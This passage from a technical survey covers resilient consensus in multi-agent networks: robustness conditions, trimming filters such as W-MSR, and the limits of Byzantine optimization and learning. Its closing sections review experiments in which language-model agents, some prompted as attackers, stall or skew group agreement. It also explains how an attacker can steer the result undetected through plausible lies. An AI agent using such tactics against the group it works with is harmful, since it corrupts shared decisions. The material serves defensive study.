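The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause contains at least one true term and one false term. The network has a large complete block of agents for "true", another for "false", and small clusters of agents for the variables and clauses. It can be divided into two groups, with no agent having more than one neighbour in the other group, only if the puzzle has a solution. The definition of robustness also allows agents to be in neither group, so the final network joins three copies of this one to ensure that at least one copy is divided completely.

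Even estimating a network's robustness to within a factor of less than 2 is hard. No fast algorithm can always do it unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Such an algorithm could distinguish networks that are only 1-robust from those that are 2-robust, which is already hard.

### Exact methods for small networks

The first algorithm for finding a network's robustness, by LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, is an exhaustive search. It starts with the highest values of r and s that the network could have and lowers them whenever it finds a pair of groups that violates the definition. Usevitch and Panagou (2019), in *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, corrected its starting point. The original capped r at the smallest number of neighbours any agent has, which is 0 if one agent hears from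 nobody. But such a network can still be 1-robust if that agent has paths to all the others.

Usevitch and Panagou replaced the search with an integer programme, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They had already given the version for r-robustness in *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018). It uses the network's Laplacian matrix L, which has one row per agent. Row i has agent i's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 in the column of each neighbour, and 0 elsewhere. Let b be a list of n zeros and ones that marks the members of a group. If agent i is in the group, the i-th entry of Lb is its number of neighbours outside the group. If it is not, the entry is zero or negative. The largest entry therefore belongs to the group's best-placed member, and the highest r for which the network is r-robust is

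r_max = min over b₁, b₂ of max(largest entry of Lb₁, largest entry of Lb₂)

where b₁ and b₂ mark disjoint non-empty groups. For the square and the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Lb₁ is (1, 1, −1, −1) and Lb₂ is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Both have a largest entry of 1, so the square is at most 1-robust.

Standard solvers handle such problems by branching, which means dividing the possible groups into cases and skipping any case that cannot improve on the best pair found so far. The worst case remains hard, but the solver also keeps a lower bound on r that rises as it works. If you only need a network to be 5-robust, you can stop once that bound reaches 5. The exhaustive search, by contrast, provides only an upper bound until it finishes.

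Usevitch and Panagou tested the exhaustive search on random networks of 7 to 15 agents and the integer programme on networks of up to 25. The exhaustive search was faster on average with seven or eight agents, but the integer programme was generally faster on larger networks. The integer programme always finished within 1,000 seconds when it had to find only r. When it had to find both r and s, it exceeded that limit on 62 of 16,800 networks, all of which were densely linked and had between 21 and 25 agents.

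The highest-ranked pair (r, s) does not directly show how many malicious agents a network can withstand under the F-total model. For example, the five-agent network with one missing link has (3,1) as its highest-ranked pair, but it tolerates one malicious agent because it is also (2,2)-robust. Usevitch and Panagou therefore start at the highest r and find the largest s for which the network is (r,s)-robust. If s is smaller than r, they lower r by one and repeat until the network is (r,r)-robust. The number of malicious agents it can withstand, F, is then r − 1.

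Tests that need less computation can settle some cases. In any pair of disjoint groups, one has at most half the agents, so a network is r-robust if every group of that size or smaller is r-reachable. Checking this needs only one list of zeros and ones instead of two, though a network can fail the test and still be r-robust. Counting links can show that a network is not r-robust, because Lee and Panagou proved that an r-robust network with two-way links has at least 3r(r − 1)/2 of them. A network of 30 agents with 300 two-way links therefore cannot be 15-robust, since that requires at least 315 links, even though each agent has 20 neighbours on average.

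### Growing a network from a robust core

You can avoid checking a large network by starting with a small one that is known to be robust and adding agents one at a time. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that an (r,s)-robust network stays (r,s)-robust if each new agent hears from at least r + s − 1 existing agents. It does not matter which ones. To see why, take any two disjoint groups in the enlarged network:

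1. If neither group contains the new agent, the old network already met one of the three conditions for this pair, and it still does.
2. If the new agent is alone in its group, it has at least r neighbours outside, so every member of that group qualifies.
3. Otherwise, remove the new agent from its group and apply the definition to the old network. If every member of the other group qualifies, or at least s agents qualify in total, this remains true when the new agent returns.
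4. The only case left is that every old member of the new agent's group qualifies but there are fewer than s of them. At most s − 1 of the new agent's neighbours are then in its own group, so at least r are outside. The new agent qualifies too, and so does its whole group.

For r-robustness, s is 1, so each new agent needs only r links. To withstand F malicious agents in total, r and s must both be F + 1, so each new agent needs 2F + 1 links. (2F + 1)-robustness, which also covers Byzantine agents and the F-local model, requires the same number of links per new agent but a larger core.

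In a preferential-attachment network, new agents are more likely to link to agents that already have many links, so a few agents become hubs. Researchers often use this process to model how real networks grow. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is a special case of the construction above, so a network grown this way from an r-robust core is r-robust if every new agent forms r links. The guarantee depends on that core, so it does not extend to every network with hubs.

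### Rings with extra links

A circulant network gives every agent the same number of neighbours. In one such network, n agents form a ring and each receives values from the k agents just before it. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* proves that this network is ⌈k/2⌉-robust for any n larger than k.

A short counting argument explains the result. Given two disjoint groups on the ring, some member i of one group is followed by a member j of the other, with no member of either group between them. If j is b places after i and b is at most k, then j hears from i and from the b − 1 agents between them, all of which are outside j's group. Its other k − b neighbours are also neighbours of i, and each is outside at least one of the two groups. Together, i and j therefore have at least k neighbours outside their own groups, counting an agent twice if it is outside both groups, so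 one of the two has at least k/2. If b is larger than k, all k of j's neighbours are outside its group.

A circulant network needs k = 4F + 1 to be (2F + 1)-robust. In the paper's simulation of 15 agents with k = 9, three misbehaving agents were placed so that no normal agent had more than two of them as neighbours. The normal agents reached agreement with F = 2, as the theorem guarantees.

### The fewest links for maximum robustness

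Lee and Panagou worked out the smallest number of two-way links with which n agents can reach the maximum robustness of ⌈n/2⌉. Writing γ for ⌈n/2⌉, they build such a network as follows:

- If n is odd, link γ + 1 agents to one another, and link each of the other γ − 2 agents to any γ of them.
- If n is even, choose γ agents and link each of them to every other agent in the network. Then choose ⌈(γ − 2)/2⌉ separate pairs among these γ agents and remove the link within each pair.

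The construction gives two of the earlier examples, the square with a diagonal for n = 4 and the complete network with one link missing for n = 5. As n grows, the number of links approaches three-quarters of the number in a complete network.

A network needs (γ,γ)-robustness to withstand the largest possible number of malicious agents under the F-total model, and this requires nearly every possible link. If n is odd, only the complete network is (γ,γ)-robust. If n is even, you can remove ⌊γ/2⌋ links from the complete network, provided that no two of them share an agent.

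The table compares networks of 30 agents. Each of the last two grows from the smallest suitable core, which has nine agents and 30 links for 5-robustness, and five agents and nine links for 3-robustness.

| Network of 30 agents | Two-way links | What W-MSR is guaranteed to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 435 | 14 malicious agents in total, or 9 Byzantine agents |
| Smallest (15,15)-robust | 428 | 14 malicious agents in total |
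| Smallest 15-robust | 323 | 7 malicious or Byzantine neighbours per normal agent |
| Grown, 5-robust | 135 | 2 malicious or Byzantine neighbours per normal agent |
| Grown, 3-robust | 84 | 1 malicious or Byzantine neighbour per normal agent |

Maximum robustness therefore requires many links, and most networks don't need it. A network designed to tolerate two bad neighbours per agent uses less than a third as many links as the complete network. A circulant network with k = 9 is also 5-robust and has 270 one-way links, equivalent to 135 two-way links, but it spreads them evenly instead of creating hubs.

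A network with the minimum number of links for a given level of robustness loses that robustness if any link fails. In simulations with nine agents, two of them Byzantine, Lee and Panagou found that the normal agents reached agreement in a 5-robust network with the fewest possible links, but failed to when one link was removed.

### What random networks provide

In many large networks, nobody designs the links. If links form independently at random, r-robustness and connectivity r have the same threshold, as we saw earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that this is also the threshold for every agent to have at least r neighbours. So as you add links to a large random network, the last obstacle to r-robustness is usually an agent with too few neighbours rather than a pair of groups with too few links between them.

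This is because a larger group can block robustness only if every member has fewer than r neighbours outside the group. Zhang and colleagues add up the probabilities of this for all groups of up to half the agents. Just above the threshold, the total tends to zero as the network grows.

Setting r to 2F + 1 gives the threshold at which W-MSR becomes reliable against F misbehaving neighbours per agent:

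p = (ln n + 2F ln ln n) / n

The average number of neighbours each agent needs grows very slowly with the size of the network, as long as F stays fixed. With F = 1, it rises from the earlier figure of about 11 in a network of a thousand agents to about 19 in a network of a million. With F = 5, it rises from about 26 to about 40. These figures are rough.

For large random networks, counting each agent's neighbours is a reasonable substitute for the full check. It doesn't prove that any particular network is robust, and it can be badly wrong if links depend on distance. Zhang and colleagues show that agents on a line, each linked to everyone within a fixed range, form an r-robust network exactly when its connectivity is at least r, provided that the line is more than three times as long as the range. This equivalence fails in two dimensions, where two tight clusters can lie side by side so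 that each agent is just within range of one agent in the other cluster. The result is the two-group network that is only 1-robust. Robots or sensors that gather in clusters could easily form a similar network.

### Relaying messages over a few hops

Agents can also relay values over their existing links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) lets each agent receive values from agents up to l hops away and adapts W-MSR to filter them.

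One malicious agent can alter every value it relays as well as its own, so discarding F values from each end is no longer enough. Each message therefore carries a record of its path. Starting with the largest value above its own, an agent discards as many values as F agents could together have produced or altered. It then does the same for the values below its own, starting with the smallest.

In one of their examples, F is 1 and agent 1 holds 2. Its neighbours, agents 2, 3 and 5, send it 4, 100 and 10. Agents 2 and 5 also correctly relay agent 4's value, 8, but agent 3 is malicious and relays it as 100. Agent 3 alone could account for both 100s, so agent 1 discards them. Explaining the 10 as well would require a second malicious agent, so agent 1 keeps the 10 and moves to (2 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 10)/5 = 6.4.

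In the condition for agreement, Yuan and Ishii count paths to an agent from outside its group, rather than its neighbours there. The paths must have at most l hops, start at different agents and share only their destination. Paths relayed by possible attackers do not count. With this change, (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness is again necessary and sufficient for agreement despite F malicious agents in total, but it must hold for every possible set of attackers.

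The square without a diagonal meets this condition for F = 1 and l = 2. Suppose its agents hold 0, 0, 1 and 1, the values at which W-MSR was stuck. Agent 1 now receives 1 directly from agent 4, and it receives agent 3's value of 1 through both agents 2 and 4. No single agent could have produced all three messages, so agent 1 keeps one of them and moves to 1/3. The other agents move in the same way, and the gap shrinks to a third of its size every round, as fast as with W-MSR on the complete network.

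Relaying messages over several hops requires more communication and stronger assumptions. Agents must know the network's layout up to l hops away, and they must be able to detect when an attacker falsifies a message's recorded path. Yuan and Ishii argue that the second assumption is mild if agents can identify their direct neighbours. For instance, if a neighbour sends a message whose recorded path omits that neighbour's name, the receiver knows that the neighbour is faulty.

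### Trusted agents and outside evidence

Another option is to protect a few agents so well that the others can rely on them. Yuan and Ishii, as well as Lee and Panagou, cite work that uses such trusted agents to reduce the number of links needed. In a simple version, an agent filters the values it receives as usual but never discards one from a trusted neighbour.

Suppose agent 1 in the square is trusted, the agents again hold 0, 0, 1 and 1, and F is 1. Agent 4 keeps agent 1's value and moves to 2/3 in the first round and 1/3 in the second. Agent 3 follows agent 4, and all four agents converge to 0. If agent 3 is malicious, the other three still agree on 0, whatever it sends. But if an attacker takes over agent 1 and sends 10, agents 2 and 4 will accept that value and leave the safe range.

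Agents may instead have evidence about their neighbours beyond the values those neighbours send. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each agent receives a trust score between 0 and 1 for every neighbour in every round. Robots might derive such scores from the physical properties of a radio signal. Individual scores can be wrong, but they average more than 1/2 for normal neighbours and less than 1/2 for malicious ones. Each agent subtracts 1/2 from every score, keeps a running total for each neighbour, and ignores neighbours whose total is negative.

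Small differences in scores add up over time. If a normal neighbour's scores average 0.6 and are independent from round to round, the probability of wrongly ignoring it is at most 14% after 100 rounds and 0.005% after 500. Every agent eventually classifies its neighbours correctly, after which plain averaging works even if attackers outnumber normal agents, as long as the normal agents are connected to one another. Mistakes in the early rounds can still bias the result, so agents collect scores for a while before they start averaging. The method fails if attackers can fake the evidence. Language models exchanging text also have no obvious equivalent of a radio signal.

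### Agreeing within communities

If a network is too weakly linked for all its agents to agree, its communities may still agree separately. In the eight-agent network with F = 2 and no attackers, groups X and Y each converge to their own value, even if the agents within a group start at slightly different values.

This is less secure than it looks. Suppose one agent in X is malicious and sends 9, while the normal agents in X hold 0 and those in Y hold 10. The normal agents in X use all their upper discards on the two 10s, so they keep the 9 and drift up to it. Their values are still within the range of all normal agents' starting values, but outside the range of those in their own community.

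To prevent this, a community can treat outsiders as if they were Byzantine. If each member has at most k neighbours outside the community and at most F members misbehave, the normal members should discard up to F + k values from each end. They will then agree within their own range if they form an (F + k + 1)-robust network among themselves, by the condition for Byzantine agents. A complete community meets this condition if it has at least 3F + 2k + 1 members, which is eight for F = 1 and k = 2.

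The median rule of Gava and colleagues has a similar effect without discarding a fixed number of values. An agent's median stays within its community's range if more than half of its neighbours are normal members of that community. In both cases, links between communities make each community harder to protect, but agreement across the whole network requires more of these links.

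## What can an attacker still do when the filter works?

On a robust enough network, trimming guarantees that the normal agents agree on a value within their initial range. An attacker can still influence that value, sometimes more effectively with plausible lies than with extreme ones.

### Steering the result within the range

In this example, a complete network has five agents and F = 1. Two normal agents start at 0, two start at 100, and the fifth agent is malicious. The normal agents' starting average is 50. The table shows where they settle, with equal weights, for four possible behaviours of the malicious agent.

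| Fifth agent | W-MSR | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50 and follows the rule | 50 | 50 |
| Sends 1,000 in every round | 60 | 1,000 |
| Starts at 100 and follows the rule | 66.7 | 60 |
| Starts at 0 and follows the rule | 33.3 | 40 |

Every normal agent discards the 1,000, but it still affects the result. The agents at 0 can discard only one high value, which is the 1,000, so they keep both 100s and move to 50. The agents at 100 discard the 1,000 and one of the 0s and move to 66.7.

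Starting at 100 works better for the attacker. The agents at 0 now receive three 100s, discard one and move to 50, while the agents at 100 discard one of the two 0s and move to 75. The gap between the two groups shrinks to a quarter every round, and all the agents end up at 66.7. If the attacker's true reading was 50, its only lie was its starting value. An honest agent with a reading of 100 would have sent exactly the same messages, so no check on behaviour could expose the attacker.

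The attacker can also choose any result between 33.3 and 66.7. If it always sends a value that is a fraction θ of the way from the lower pair to the upper pair, the normal agents settle on 100(1 + θ)/3.

Plain averaging does better than W-MSR against the two plausible lies, because W-MSR's trimming removes values from the smaller group and so gives the larger group extra weight. W-MSR's advantage is that it limits the damage from the worst lie.

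This hardly matters when the normal agents start close together. If the two pairs were thermometers reading 20.0 and 20.4 degrees, the same two lies would give 20.13 or 20.27. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, robots choosing a common heading may not care which one they get, as long as an attacker cannot pull them in an arbitrary direction. But if the agents are warehouses that average their stock to calculate the total, an average of 66.7 instead of 50 overstates the total by a third.

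### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose there is no attacker, and four of the five agents hold 0 while the fifth holds 9. Each agent at 0 receives a single 9 and discards it. The agent at 9 receives four 0s, discards one and moves to 2.25, then keeps falling towards 0. The group settles on 0, although its average was 1.8. If the 9 came from the only sensor close enough to detect a leak, the group would miss the leak.

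If one of the agents at 0 is malicious, it can decide whether the outlier affects the result. If it keeps sending 0, the normal agents settle on 0. If it copies the outlier's current value in every round, the other agents receive two high values and keep one, so the normal agents settle on 3.

A cleverer filter would not solve this. The agents at 0 receive the same messages whether the agent at 9 is honest or malicious. If it is malicious, all the normal agents started at 0, so they must stay there. Since they can't distinguish the two cases, they must also stay at 0 when the agent at 9 is honest. This argument applies to any algorithm that guarantees agreement within the range of the normal agents' starting values, even if agents relay messages.

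Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, turn this argument into a bound for the F-local model. Let T be a group of agents such that nobody outside it has more than F neighbours in it. If the agents in T hold b and all the others hold a, any algorithm with this guarantee must settle on a. It then misses the true average by

(|T| / n) · |b − a|

The loss can be large even on a network where W-MSR is guaranteed to work. In one of their examples, three-quarters of the agents form a fully connected core. Each remaining agent is linked to three core agents, and no two of these outer agents share a core neighbour. The network is 3-robust, which is enough for F = 1. If the 75 core agents start at 0 and the 25 outer agents start at 100, the average is 25. But the group must settle on 0, because each core agent has only one outer neighbour and the F-local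 model therefore allows all 25 outer agents to be malicious.

To find the worst case for a given network, you need the largest such group T, and Sundaram and Gharesifard show that finding its size is NP-hard.

### Agreeing on several numbers at once

Agents may have to agree on several numbers at once, such as a position, a set of probabilities or the parameters of a model. The obvious method runs W-MSR on each coordinate separately. This keeps each coordinate within the range of the normal agents' values, but the resulting point can still lie outside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those values. For points in a plane, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

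Suppose four normal robots are in a straight corridor that runs diagonally across a map, two at (0, 0) and two at (100, 100), in metres. Their convex hull is the line between those points. A fifth robot is malicious, and F is 1. In every round, it reports the highest x-coordinate and the lowest y-coordinate among the normal robots. These are the two plausible lies from the table, one for each coordinate, so x settles on 66.7 and y on 33.3. Both values are within the normal robots' range, but the agreed meeting point is about 24 metres outside the corridor.

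With three coordinates, this can happen without an attacker. Suppose three agents in a complete network are each certain of a different outcome, with probabilities (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In each coordinate, with F = 1, the two agents at 0 discard the 1 they receive and stay at 0, while the agent at 1 drifts down to 0. All three end up at (0, 0, 0), which gives every outcome a probability of zero.

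### Safe points and centerpoints

An agent can stay in the convex hull of the normal agents' values by moving part of the way towards a safe point. This is a point that lies in that hull no matter which F of the values come from attackers.

One way to find a safe point is to use a Tverberg partition, which divides the values into F + 1 groups whose convex hulls all share at least one point. At most F groups contain an attacker's value, so at least one group contains only normal values. Any point shared by all the hulls is in that group's hull and is therefore safe.

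*Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint* (Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a centerpoint, which extends the median to several dimensions. For N values with d coordinates each, a centerpoint is a point such that, however you divide the space with a line or plane, the side containing the point also contains at least N/(d + 1) of the values. If N/(d + 1) is larger than F, a centerpoint must lie within the normal agents' hull. Otherwise, a line or plane could separate it from all the normal values, and its side would contain at most F values, all from attackers, which is fewer than the definition requires.

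Abbas and colleagues show that N > (d + 1)F is also necessary. With d = 2 and F = 1, three values are not enough. If they form a triangle, removing each corner in turn leaves one of the three sides, and no point lies on all three. More values give the agent more choice. *Interplay Between Resilience and Accuracy in Resilient Vector Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks* (2020) illustrates this with six points in a plane, for which a whole region is safe against one attacker.

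The table gives the smallest number of values, including its own, that an agent needs to guarantee that a safe point exists. The last two columns compare the share of attackers an agent can tolerate in theory with the share it can tolerate when using a fast approximate method for finding Tverberg partitions.

| Coordinates, d | Values needed, F = 1 | Values needed, F = 2 | Share of attackers must be below | With the fast Tverberg method |
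|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 12 | 23 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 |
| 100 | 102 | 203 | 1/101 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |

Wang, Mou and Sundaram (2025), in *Resilience for Distributed Consensus With Constraints*, assume one more value than this, which is (d + 1)F + 2. When the agents hold single numbers (d = 1), that total is the usual minimum of 2F + 1 neighbours plus the agent itself. Agreement also depends on how the network is linked.

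Exact centerpoints take too long to compute when the dimension d is large. For many years, the best methods with a running time polynomial in d found only points that tolerate a share of attackers proportional to 1/d². *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension* (Dutta and Pisula, 2026) raises this share to a constant divided by d · log d · log log d, close to the theoretical limit. The method starts with a pool of candidate points and repeatedly replaces one with a point from deep inside a small random sample, so points near the edge gradually disappear from the pool. Its running time grows roughly as d⁵·⁵. A 2024 polynomial-time algorithm had already reached a share proportional to 1/d for slightly perturbed data, but it needs at least 2⁸⁰ steps.

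To tolerate one attacker while agreeing on a model with a million parameters, an agent would need values from more than a million neighbours, even with faster computation. Learning systems therefore often trim each parameter separately, although the result can then fall outside the convex hull of the honest agents' values.

### Minimizing a shared cost

In distributed optimization, each agent i has a private cost function fᵢ(x), and the agents try to agree on the x that minimizes the average of all their costs. If each cost is the squared distance between x and the agent's own reading, the best x is the average reading. In a common method, each agent alternates between averaging its estimate of x with its neighbours' estimates and taking a small step that lowers its own cost.

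Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when nobody misbehaves, a single attacker can make it return any value and remain undetected. The attacker only has to follow the algorithm with a false cost function. Suppose three normal agents have the costs x², (x − 3)² and (x − 6)², so the sum of their costs is lowest at x = 3. An attacker that wants the answer to be 100 can pretend its cost is (x − 391)². The sum of all four costs is lowest at x = (0 + 3 + 6 + 391)/4 = 100, and the algorithm has to return that value because an honest agent could have had the same cost function.

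Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, show that no algorithm can guarantee the optimum for the normal agents alone, even on a complete network. In the example with four agents at 0 and one at 9, the optimum is 1.8 if the agent at 9 is honest and 0 if it is Byzantine. The other agents receive the same messages in both cases, so any answer is wrong in at least one.

Sundaram and Gharesifard therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. Each agent applies W-MSR and then takes its own step:

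xᵢ(t+1) = (weighted average of the values kept) − ηₜ · dᵢ(t)

Here dᵢ(t) is the slope of the agent's cost at that weighted average, and ηₜ is a step size that shrinks towards zero slowly enough that its values still add up to infinity. If the slopes are bounded and the network meets the usual robustness condition, the normal agents reach consensus and end up in the range between their lowest and highest individual optima. Above that range, every normal agent's cost slopes upwards, so its own step takes it back down, and trimming prevents an attacker from pulling it further up. The same happens in reverse below the range. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, this resilience comes with a loss in optimality.

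Even then, the agents may never settle on one value. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example with F = 1 and a complete network of five agents. Three have the cost x², one has the cost (x − 9)², and the fifth is malicious:

1. The malicious agent copies the three agents with the cost x². They discard the fourth agent's value, and everyone moves towards 0.
2. Once the fourth agent is close to 0, the malicious agent sends a value above it. The others now discard that value and keep the fourth agent's, so everyone moves towards a compromise between 0 and 9.
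3. The malicious agent goes back to copying the first three, and the cycle repeats.

The normal agents' values stay close together but swing between two levels forever. Under W-MSR alone, agents that have reached the same value stay there. Here, each agent's own objective function keeps pulling its value away from the others', which gives the attacker another chance to influence them.

For a complete network with n > 3F, Su and Vaidya's algorithms minimise a weighted average of the normal agents' cost functions. At least N − F of the N normal agents are guaranteed a weight of 1/(2(N − F)) or more. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, at least four of the seven normal agents each have a weight of at least 1/8. No algorithm can guarantee that more than N − F normal agents have a nonzero weight.

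The first of these algorithms trims slopes instead of values. The agents use exact agreement to share their complete cost functions. For each possible x, they discard the F steepest upward slopes and the F steepest downward slopes, then choose an x at which the remaining slopes add up to zero. With the same five agents, this gives 0 if the malicious agent claims the cost x² and 3 if it claims (x − 9)². W-MSR gave the same results when the attacker copied the majority or the outlier, respectively.

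The problem is easier when all the agents' cost functions have at least one optimum in common, as in the second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015). That shared optimum remains optimal however the costs are weighted, so ignoring some agents cannot rule it out.

### Recent work on learning

The same limits affect cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents act in a shared environment, receive private rewards and try to maximize their average reward. In one common design, each agent has an actor, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Each agent averages its critic's parameters with its neighbours' so that every critic reflects the whole team's rewards.

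Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that existing defences only bring the agents close to the result they would have reached without an attack, and that it is generally hard to determine how close. They give two reasons why trimming leaves a bias. First, an attacker's messages may stay within the accepted range. Second, agent A may keep agent B's value while B discards A's, which shifts the average even if both are honest.

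Their own method reaches the same limits as learning without an attack, but under a weaker threat model. All the agents are honest, and the attacker can only alter or drop messages on the links, corrupting at most F transmissions across the network per time step. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which relay them once. A receiver accepts a set of parameters only if at least r − F identical copies arrive, where r is larger than 2F.

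For this to work, the network must be (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant. For every pair of agents, count the routes between them that have at most two hops, including any direct link. There must be either at least r of these routes or at most r − 2F − 1, and the pairs with at least r must connect the whole network. With F = 1 and r = 3, every pair needs either three or more routes or none at all, and a receiver accepts a message after two matching copies:

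- If a pair has three routes, at least two correct copies arrive, and the attacker can produce only one false copy.
- If a pair has no routes, the attacker can still produce only one copy, so neither agent accepts anything from the other.

All accepted messages are therefore correct, and acceptance is always mutual, which removes both sources of bias. Checking this condition takes at most on the order of n³ steps, whereas checking r-robustness is coNP-complete. Lee and Panagou also give a simple construction that links r agents to every other agent. For ten agents, it uses 24 of the 45 possible links when F = 1 and r = 3, and 35 when F = 2 and r = 5.

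The test used ten simulated agents that had to form a circle around a landmark, with F = 1 and F = 2 and five random seeds. The method matched the rewards of ordinary learning without an attack, while a trimmed mean and another published defence did worse. The agents used small neural networks, although the convergence proof covers only linear models. The fairly simple attack added a positive offset to messages on F randomly chosen links of one agent.

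Matching copies show what an agent sent, but not whether it was true. If an agent lies about its own parameters, all its neighbours relay the same lie. The method therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility results for dishonest agents, and it would not stop the attacker that lied about its starting value.

Wang and colleagues do allow Byzantine agents, but in their problem each agent has its own constraint, and the agents must agree on a point that satisfies every constraint. Averaging each coordinate separately could violate a constraint, so each update must stay within the convex hull of the normal neighbours' values and give at least a minimum weight to a minimum number of those neighbours. Under these conditions, the normal agents approach agreement exponentially fast, and Wang and colleagues apply the method to an example of safe multi-agent learning. The method requires redundancy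 in both the network's links and the constraints. The network condition is hard to check, so they provide a stricter one that is easier to verify and to use in designing a network.

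## Do language-model agents behave as the theory assumes?

The theorems apply to agents that compute each new value by a formula. With a language-model agent, a program instead sends the model a prompt each round containing the agent's instructions, its current value and its neighbours' messages, and takes the next value from the model's reply. The model may average the values it sees, but nothing guarantees that it will.

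The proofs that W-MSR leads to agreement rely on five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Each normal agent moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values it keeps | The agent stays in the safe range |
| Every weight in that average is at least α | Agents at the extremes move inwards, and no others take their place |
| Messages are numbers that arrive as sent | Agents can sort them, and a received value is one that the sender really holds |
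| At most F agents misbehave, in total or in each neighbourhood | Trimming removes every value outside the safe range |
| The network has the links its designer thinks it has | Some agent at the extremes always keeps a less extreme value |

### Staying in range is easier than agreeing

Suppose a program trims the incoming values as in W-MSR and shows the model only the agent's own value and the values that remain. The safety lemma still holds if the model's answer lies between the smallest and largest of these, because they are all within the normal agents' current range. It doesn't matter how the model picks its answer, or whether it would pick the same one again. The program can keep the answer between these limits by clipping, which replaces any answer outside them with the nearest limit.

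Agreement requires more than answering with a kept value. Suppose a complete network has four agents, F = 1 and no attackers, and two agents hold 0 while the other two hold 10. Each agent discards one of the two values that differ from its own, which leaves it with a 0 and a 10. If every agent answers with the kept value that differs from its own, the two pairs swap values in every round and never agree.

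The minimum weight α rules this out. Suppose an agent has k values to average, including its own, with sum S, smallest value a and largest value b. Its answer is a weighted average with every weight at least α exactly when it lies between

αS + (1 − kα)a and αS + (1 − kα)b.

An agent that holds 5, keeps 4, 6 and 7, and has α = 0.1 can therefore answer anything from 4.6 to 6.4. To satisfy the proof, a language model has to keep its answer away from both ends of the kept range in every round, but it doesn't have to calculate an average.

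Rounding to whole numbers can also prevent agreement. If the same four agents hold 4, 4, 5 and 5, W-MSR with equal weights gives 4.33 for the first two and 4.67 for the others. These round back to 4 and 5, so the agents stay one apart forever. Trimming the whole list, as in MSR, avoids this case because every agent then keeps one 4 and one 5.

Under the definition that Tekriwal and colleagues formalized, an honest language-model agent that breaks the update rule by mistake, even once, is malicious and counts towards F. If more than F agents make such mistakes, the theorem no longer guarantees agreement, even if nobody is attacking.

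### How models negotiate a number

Early evidence suggested that language-model agents often reach agreement by averaging. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 100 and asked the group to reach a common value, without suggesting a method. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Most of the time, each agent moved to the average of everyone's current values. Across 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final value was usually close to the initial average, and it varied less in larger groups.

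The exceptions matter more for the proofs. Some agents left their own value out of the average, which breaks the minimum-weight condition. Others copied another agent's value, and in one run two agents kept swapping values, as in the example above. Some kept their own value and waited for the others to move to it. In another run, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81, so it moved toward 81 itself, and the others gradually followed.

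Chen and colleagues also used prompts to make agents suggestible or stubborn. Two suggestible agents tended to oscillate, but groups of ten often agreed because agents moved to where most of the group was. Several stubborn agents could split a group into clusters. An honest agent with a stubborn prompt is malicious in the theory's sense, like the thermometer stuck at 50.

### Groups that fail without an attacker

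Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested agreement more strictly, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each honest agent starts with a random integer from 0 to 50, and no agent has any reason to prefer one result to another. Each round then has three steps:

1. Each agent reads a summary of the previous round, which includes everyone's values and shortened versions of their reasons, along with its own private notes.
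2. It broadcasts a new value and a short justification to all the others.
3. It votes on whether to stop. The run ends when two-thirds of all agents, attackers included, vote to stop. After 50 rounds without such a vote, the run counts as no consensus.

Consensus is valid only if all honest agents hold the same value and at least one honest agent started with it. Resilient asymptotic consensus is looser and would let agents that start at 10, 20 and 40 settle on 23.

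Without attackers, agents can easily reach valid consensus in the second round if they all copy the lowest value from the first. Yet only 41.6% of 600 such runs ended in valid consensus.

| Runs without attackers | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 agents | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 agents | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that attackers may be present | 59.1% |
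| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |

Removing the warning also halved the time that the Qwen3-14B groups took to agree. Berdoz and colleagues say the second prompt omits any reference to attackers, but the prompt they print also tells the agents that everyone is honest and that they should trust one another. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and a prompt with neither might give a different result.

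In some runs, Berdoz and colleagues added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They call the attackers Byzantine, but each had to send the same message to everyone, and the theory calls such agents malicious. Even one attacker sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus, mostly by stalling agreement until the run ran out of time. Runs rarely stopped on an invalid result.

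The design of the game may explain part of this. The prompt told attackers to prevent agreement, so the experiment gives little evidence about attackers who want the group to settle on a particular number. The voting rule also made stalling easy. With three or four attackers who never vote to stop, the run can end only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. The instructions for honest agents mostly say that only honest agents have to match, but one line says that all agents must propose the same value to win.

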